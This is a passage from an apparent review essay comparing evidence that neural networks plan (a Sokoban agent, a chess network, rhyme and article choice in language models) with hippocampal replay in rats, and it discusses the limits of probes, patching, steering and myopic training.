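Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, so the network may have learned something about sacrifices in particular. The sample also contains only puzzles the network solved, so it can't show what happens when the network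 chooses badly.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looked ahead varied greatly with the position. The network also represented several lines of play, which partly answers the objection to the first study that a network representing only one line could simply have recognised it.

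The other study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), dealt with failures. It repeated the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences about moves, can override the result of look-ahead. Attempts to relate replay to choice face the same problem. If an animal plans a good route but then acts out of habit, its replay will fail to predict its choice.

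### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model writing a rhyming couplet may choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line, or choose it earlier and write the line to fit.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They used a tool that breaks the model's activity into features, many of which stand for recognisable words or ideas. Features for the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, and editing these features changed that line.

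*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this case to propose two requirements for planning. The model has to represent the future word at an earlier point in the text, and that representation has to influence all the words leading up to the future word. The second requirement matters because an edit to the representation might change only the final word. If the model has planned to end with "habit" instead of "rabbit", it should write a different line so that "habit" makes sense at the end.

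A line written towards a chosen word is good evidence of a goal signal but weaker evidence of planning, because the model might settle on "rabbit" by association and then write towards it, without comparing how different lines would turn out. The two candidates could be options the model was comparing, or just words that rhyme with "grab it". Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that this study's explanations are valid only for the prompts it examined.

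*What's the plan?* (2026) offers simpler measures that researchers can apply to many models. It steers a model by adding a vector to its activations so that it writes a line with a different rhyme. Across the models tested, steering could change the rhyme, and in a second task it could change the answer to a question. One measure counts how often the new rhyme returns when the model regenerates the endings of lines it wrote under steering. The rhyme should return often if the model wrote the whole line towards it, but not if steering affected only the last word.

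Rhyming words often share their last letters, so they may also share a final token, which could make some models easier to steer than others. *What's the plan?* checked how similar these tokens were in each model and concluded that their similarity was not a major cause of the differences between models.

The main negative result comes from *Where's the Plan?* by Ma and Rui (2026), who tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. They trained probes to decode the coming rhyme at the break between the two lines. The probes succeeded in all three families and did better in larger models. These results alone would suggest that planning is common and increases with model size.

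Activation patching, however, showed that only Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, relied on the rhyme information at the line break. In its earlier layers, the last word of the first line controlled the rhyme, and at about the thirtieth layer control passed to the line break. Ma and Rui found that five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the model's capacity to route the rhyme to the line break. In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect. Those models kept using the last word of the first line throughout the second line.

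The maze baseline applies here too. If the first line ends in "light", most good second lines will end in "-ight", so a probe can predict the rhyme by detecting "light". A harder test would use many couplets whose first lines all end in "light" and have the probe predict whether the second line will end in "night" or "sight". The probe could not predict this from the last word of the first line, because that word would always be the same.

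The two studies used different interventions, which may explain why steering changed rhymes in many models while patching the line break usually did nothing. Steering adds a signal that may be much stronger than anything the model normally produces, so it shows that such a signal can change the rhyme. Patching copies in activity at its natural strength and leaves the last word of the first line visible. A model that can still use that word might be unaffected by the patch, yet change its rhyme when researchers add a stronger signal. The patching result is more relevant to whether a model normally plans its rhyme.

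A negative result in the other models doesn't rule out planning elsewhere in them. They might choose a rhyme after the second line has begun, or spread the information over several positions, so that changing any one position has little effect. One positive result also doesn't show that larger models plan more, since Gemma-3-27B may differ from the others in ways besides size.

### Grading the evidence

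In the table, "prior structure" includes anything that a probe could read from the input without help from the network.

| Question | Sokoban | Chess | Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rhymes in Ma and Rui's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More than chance | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the prompts studied | Yes |
| 2. More than prior structure | Mostly: the plan became readable during training | Partly: a weaker network misses these moves | Partly: the candidate words were not in the prompt | Doubtful: the first line gives the rhyme away |
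| 3. Relates to each choice | Yes | Yes in solved puzzles, but other preferences can override it | Partly: two candidates were active at once | Yes, but so does the first line |
| 4. Follows the goal and map | Mostly: the plan missed some new shortcuts | Partly: small changes to the board alter the result | Weak test | Weak test |
| 5. Specific edits change choice | Yes | Partly: patching weakens one line of play but does not insert another | Yes | Only in Gemma-3-27B |
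| 6. Rivals excluded | Mostly: the connections contain part of a model | Partly | No | No |

The fourth question is a weak test of planning in rhymes because the obvious way to change the goal is to change the last word of the first line. A model that attends back to that word would pass without planning.

The evidence for planning is strongest in the Sokoban networks. Researchers can read these networks' plans, improve them with extra computation, edit them and trace how the connections build them. No single signal in an animal experiment has passed as many of the six tests. The chess network probably looks ahead in difficult tactical positions, but there is less evidence that it chooses between the lines of play it represents. The evidence supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme in advance. In most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, however, a readable rhyme at the line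 break had almost no influence on what the model wrote.

The second, third and fifth tests are much easier to run in a network than in an animal. Researchers can create an untrained copy of the network, whereas even a young rat has had some experience before they record from it. They can also collect thousands of choices, and return the network to exactly the same state and change only one thing. The edit for a single path takes one line of arithmetic in the Sokoban network, but nobody has yet managed it in a rat that is about to choose.

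The fourth test is easy to run in a network, but it is often less demanding than in a rat because the new goal or barrier is usually visible in the input. The first test can be harder to run in a network. Researchers can learn what a place cell represents by watching the rat, but in a network they first have to guess what a plan would look like. Bush and colleagues tried two guesses, arrows on a map and a list of actions, and only the arrows were correct. If they had tried only the list, they might have concluded that the network had no plan.

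Access to every connection helps with the sixth test only if researchers can interpret what they find. Taufeeque and colleagues could do so because each square of the Sokoban board has its own place in the network, but they still could not label 21 of the 96 channels.

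## Where the comparison between brains and networks misleads

The Sokoban networks have passed more of the six tests than any signal recorded from a rat. This does not show that the networks plan better than rats, because the same test can measure different things in a brain and in a network.

### What counts as "before acting"

A rat that pauses at a junction can think without moving, so researchers can separate brain activity before a choice from activity during it. A language model usually has no such pause, because it starts on the next token as soon as it finishes the last, and it uses a fixed amount of computation for each one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, contrast this with people, who think ahead while speaking.

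If a probe detects "rabbit" halfway through a line of verse, that doesn't show that the model planned the whole line, because it may have written the first half without regard to that word. Researchers have to say which action they claim was planned, and look for the representation before the first token that should depend on it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two requirements similar to those in the rhyme example. A model's representation of a later word must cause it to write that word, and must also shape the words before it. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would meet only the first requirement, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

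Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the coming noun, models that had chosen "an" correctly did worse, but performance hardly changed where "a" was correct. The coming noun therefore influenced the choice of article, but it was only one word ahead, and nothing suggests that the model was comparing "accountant" with other ways to finish the sentence.

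The same models planned much less when completing couplets, and wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that mark the end of a line of verse caused the models to retrieve the sound they had to match from the first line. Changing the features for that sound made the larger models produce a new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the lines written under this change led into the new rhyme no better than the original lines did, so the models had a target sound but did not build the line towards it.

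How far ahead a model's activity predicts its output also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activity before each token carried about later tokens. The activity was informative mainly about the next few tokens in text generated from an artificial grammar, but about tokens much further ahead in path-finding problems. These results measure what information the activity contains, so they don't show that the model used it.

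A language model can gain something like a pause by producing filler tokens, which carry no content but allow more computation. Wu and colleagues found evidence that models use these tokens to prepare their answers when multiplying numbers. Using filler tokens this way is closer to holding the Sokoban agent still than to finding a future word mid-sentence.

### Preparing for later words

Training also differs. A model that learns to predict text has a reason to store information for later words, even if it never compares two ways of continuing. The reason lies in how the training signal reaches each position. The total error is the sum of the errors ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, one for each position in the text. Later positions can read the activity at position i, so that activity affects their errors as well as its own. The training signal for position i is therefore

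∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, summed over all later positions j

where ∇ᵢ measures how an error responds to the weights as the model uses them at position i. The first term rewards features that help with the next token. The sum rewards features that help later, even if they are useless now.

Wu and colleagues used the term pre-caching for learning such features. Their alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. In a passage about football, for example, a feature for football helps predict the next word and probably the word five places on. A probe could therefore use it to predict both, although the model computed it only for the next word.

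Myopic training removes the sum from the training signal to separate the two explanations. A myopic model can still use its earlier activity, but training no longer rewards that activity for being useful later.

The first experiment used a task that required preparation. At each position, a small model received a random number x. It usually had to repeat the number, but sometimes had to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The model could easily produce the sum only if it calculated sin(10x) as each number arrived, which didn't help with its current answer. With ordinary training, the error was between 0.003 and 0.1, depending on how often the task required the sum. With myopic training, it was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero. The ordinary model prepared its answers even when the task required the sum only 1% of the time.

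This is clear evidence of preparation, but the model had no options to compare. It prepared for something that might be needed later, depending on factors outside its control.

Ordinary text gave a different result. GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, had a prediction error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier words at all. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier words, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew in larger models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But those models had already had ordinary training before the myopic training began, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of undoing it.

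*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing, to the two available in 2024. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position, the model may also compute it at others where it has no use. A feature that looks like preparation may therefore just be a calculation that the model performs at every position.

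Rofin and colleagues also found a much larger effect of myopic training than Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2. In very small models trained on children's stories, the error was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The two experiments used different texts and models. As the two papers describe their methods, Rofin and colleagues also blocked the signal that teaches a model which parts of its earlier activity to pass on, whereas Wu and colleagues left it in place. This could account for some of the difference, so the larger gap may overstate how much these models prepare.

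Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2, a language model with about two billion parameters. For each feature, they compared how much removing it changed the model's next prediction with how much it changed later ones. They also trained a simple probe to predict words up to five tokens ahead from the model's activity. The features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less to the probe than features that mattered mainly for the next word. So when a probe reads a future word from ordinary text, it may be relying mostly on breadcrumbs, which are features the model computes for the next word that also happen to carry information about later ones. The result is a correlation across the features of one model, measured on average text rather than on problems that call for a plan.

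A gap between ordinary and myopic training would not measure planning. The sine task produced a large gap even though it involved no choice. Writing "an accountant" could involve looking ahead without producing a gap, because working out "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, "an", and even myopic training would reward that.

Text prediction may also put less pressure on models to plan than a maze puts on a rat. A rat that takes the wrong door misses the chocolate. During text-prediction training, the next word always comes from the training text, so a model that predicts "a" instead of "an" never has to continue from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may be under more of it. The Sokoban networks learned from the results of their own moves, which may be one reason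 the evidence for planning is stronger in them. We therefore can't conclude much about networks in general from weak planning in a model trained mainly to predict text.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers use the word "decode" for both replay and a network's plans, but they usually get the training labels differently. They train a place-cell decoder on the rat's position as it runs, not on the routes it will take later. They usually train a network probe on the output it is meant to predict, for example by pairing activations at a line break with the rhyme the model went on to write. If both decoders predict the next choice, the place-cell result is more surprising, because the probe could have learned any pattern that correlated with the answer.

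One weakness of the place-cell method is its assumption that a cell represents the same location at rest as it did during running. A probe trained on activity from the moment of interest does not need that assumption.

A good control can narrow the other gap. In the sine task, sin(10x) has almost no linear relation to x, so a linear probe could not calculate it from the input, and the model must have done the calculation when the probe succeeded. Ma and Rui used a different control for their rhyme probes. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than word frequencies alone. In couplets, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme much better, although the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average. The signal is therefore specific to couplets. But they point out that the line break might only collect information from the end of the first line, without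 any later step using it, and the patching results in most of their models fit that explanation.

Features are a closer match to the place-cell method. Researchers can identify a feature for "accountant" from the texts that activate it most, then check whether it is active before the model writes the word. They take the label from one situation and apply it in another, as neuroscientists do with place fields. Hanna and Ameisen found that their planning features seemed to represent the word in general, not only during planning. In both brains and networks, the activity may not reflect planning. A feature for accounting could be active because the sentence mentions financial records, just as a rat could replay a place because it remembers being there. Hanna and Ameisen therefore needed to switch the features off to show that they affected the choice of "an".

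A more flexible decoder does not solve the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. A researcher using such a mapping could therefore find a route planner in a network that does not plan routes.

### What an edit can add or hide

Edits to a network can create activity that the network never produces by itself, even though they look much cleaner than pulses to a rat's brain. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across many methods. Some experiments, including those of Lindsey and colleagues, multiply features by as much as 15. This may be harmless, or it may make the network use a mechanism that normally plays no part in the behaviour.

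Even a modest edit can do this. Suppose a network turns left or right in a maze. Unit A is 1 when the goal is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but nothing reads A. Unit D is always 0, but a negative value in D would make the network turn right. A researcher tests a direction that combines the two units equally. On a run with the goal on the left, the researcher replaces the activity along that direction with its value from a run with the goal on the right. The activity then changes as follows:

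(A, D) = (1, 0) becomes (0, −1)

The network turns right because the edit has used information from a unit that has no effect to drive a unit that does not normally change. The researcher mistakenly concludes that the edited direction carries the goal. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through such a dormant pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports that other researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. It also provides test cases where researchers know which edits mislead, so they can check how well warning methods work.

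An edit can also miss an important mechanism because other parts of the network may compensate. When Ma and Rui patched attention heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B one at a time, no single head had a measurable effect, and patching the top three together did almost nothing. Patching the top five made the model switch to the other rhyme 46% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activity at the line break in the best layer. If they had stopped at three, they might have concluded that these heads had no role.

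Ma and Rui also tried steering the models towards a new rhyme. Steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, where steering worked only at the last word of the first line. Other researchers could change rhymes in many models by steering, and where they steered now seems to explain this better than how strongly they steered.

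Brain stimulation has its own side effects, such as silencing the whole hippocampus or moving place fields. Rats can compensate too, as they do when they keep alternating after hippocampal damage. An intervention's failure to change behaviour is therefore weak evidence in both brains and networks.

These problems are easier to check in networks. Researchers can compare edited activity with its natural range, and copy activity from real runs instead of multiplying it. As a control, they can also make an equally large change with the wrong content. When Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the end of the first line with zeros, or with activity from a sentence about the weather, the model almost never produced the target rhyme. The comparison with rats would be fairer if experimenters could replace one replay with another of the same length.

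### Grid cells in trained networks

Similar activity in a trained network and a brain does not establish that both developed it for the same reason, as the dispute over grid cells shows. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, reported that networks trained on path integration develop similar units if the units' activity cannot be negative. This suggested that animals have grid cells because they need to keep track of their position.

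Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test how general the result was. They counted a network as having possible grid cells if even one unit passed a threshold. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed grids.

The outcome depended on how the network had to report its position during training. Grids did not appear when it gave coordinates, or when each output unit had a simple bump of activity around one place. They appeared when the bump had a dip around it, as in

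f(d) = a exp(−d²/2s²) − b exp(−d²/2w²)

Here d is the distance from the unit's preferred place, a and s are the height and width of the bump, and b and w are the depth and width of the dip. In a network, a pattern that favours nearby activity and suppresses activity further out tends to break up into evenly spaced peaks. So the target already contained much of what was needed to produce a grid, including the grid's spacing, which increased with the width of the bump.

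Even with a dip, most settings failed. In one search of theoretically favourable settings, only one of 1,086 runs had higher grid scores than the best-known target, and two runs with the same settings but different random starting points did poorly. When the output units varied in size and number of fields, as place cells do, the networks still tracked position well but the grids disappeared.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory correctly predicted which networks would develop grids and which would not, so the failed networks confirmed it. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) maintained in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that networks almost never learn grids from path integration unless researchers insert them by other means. *Testing Assumptions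 Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

These positions are closer than they sound, because a theory can correctly predict which targets produce grids even if those targets are unlike anything in the brain. The critics are more convincing when they argue that path integration alone is not enough, but it may still be part of the explanation. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review, reports that networks trained only to represent position efficiently can produce hexagonal grids whose axes do not line up. Adding path integration can produce grid cells with aligned axes, as in the brain.

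A close statistical match does not show that a network works like the brain either. Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in some of these networks, yet the networks predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. They suspect that networks with more varied activity predict better just because the statistical method has more patterns to draw on, but their evidence is preliminary.

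Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that different training goals can lead to the same activity, and that one goal can lead to different kinds of activity. This applies equally to replay. A network that learned to plan and also developed replay would show that the two can occur together. To argue that planning explains replay in rats, researchers would have to vary the network's design, report how often replay appeared, and check that they had not built it into the network or its training targets.

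### Experience replay and written reasoning

Machine learning has its own use of the word "replay". In experience replay, an agent stores records of its past steps, each with the starting situation, the action, the reward and the resulting situation. During training, it draws records from the store, often at random, and learns from them again. This lets the agent learn more from each experience, but the records it draws need not form a path. Once training ends, the agent can act without the store.

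An artificial agent that uses experience replay may or may not plan. The closest parallel in a rat, if there is one, is the use of hippocampal replay to learn for later. Even that similarity is loose, because programmers decide when the agent draws on its stored experiences, while no one sets the timing of a rat's replay.

Comparing a language model's written chain of thought to a rat replaying a path can also mislead. The chain of thought is text that the model produces before its final answer, so anyone can read it without decoding the model's activity. It is more like a person thinking aloud. Hanna and Ameisen therefore distinguish written plans from the internal planning they study.

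Written reasoning can still be part of planning, because each token becomes input for the next. A model that writes out two routes and where each leads before choosing one may be using that text to choose, or it may have already settled on an answer and written reasons to fit. Researchers can test this by editing a step, for example to say that one route is closed, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

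### Planning without replay, and replay without planning

A network can plan without anything that looks like hippocampal replay. The Sokoban networks represent a route as directions distributed across a map of the board, so a researcher looking only for bursts of activity that run along a path could miss the plan. The proposed spacetime attractor would also settle on several future steps at the same time. The absence of replay-like sequences in a language model is therefore not evidence that it cannot plan.

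Replay or preplay in a network is not enough to show that the network is planning. Noise can produce path-like sequences in a network trained only to track its position, and randomly connected clusters of cells can produce preplay, even though neither network has a goal or a choice to make.

Researchers still disagree about what replay does in rats, so even an exact match between a network and a rat would not settle whether the network plans. If a network behaved like the rats in the eight-arm maze, it would often replay an old goal and then go somewhere else, with no detectable link between the replay and where it went. Few people would take this as evidence of planning. If its sequences instead pointed towards the next goal, as in the arena with 36 wells, they would look more like planning, but the network might have chosen its goal before they began.

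Evidence from artificial networks can't settle that dispute either. The Sokoban results show that one kind of system can learn to plan, but they don't show that a rat's hippocampus works the same way.
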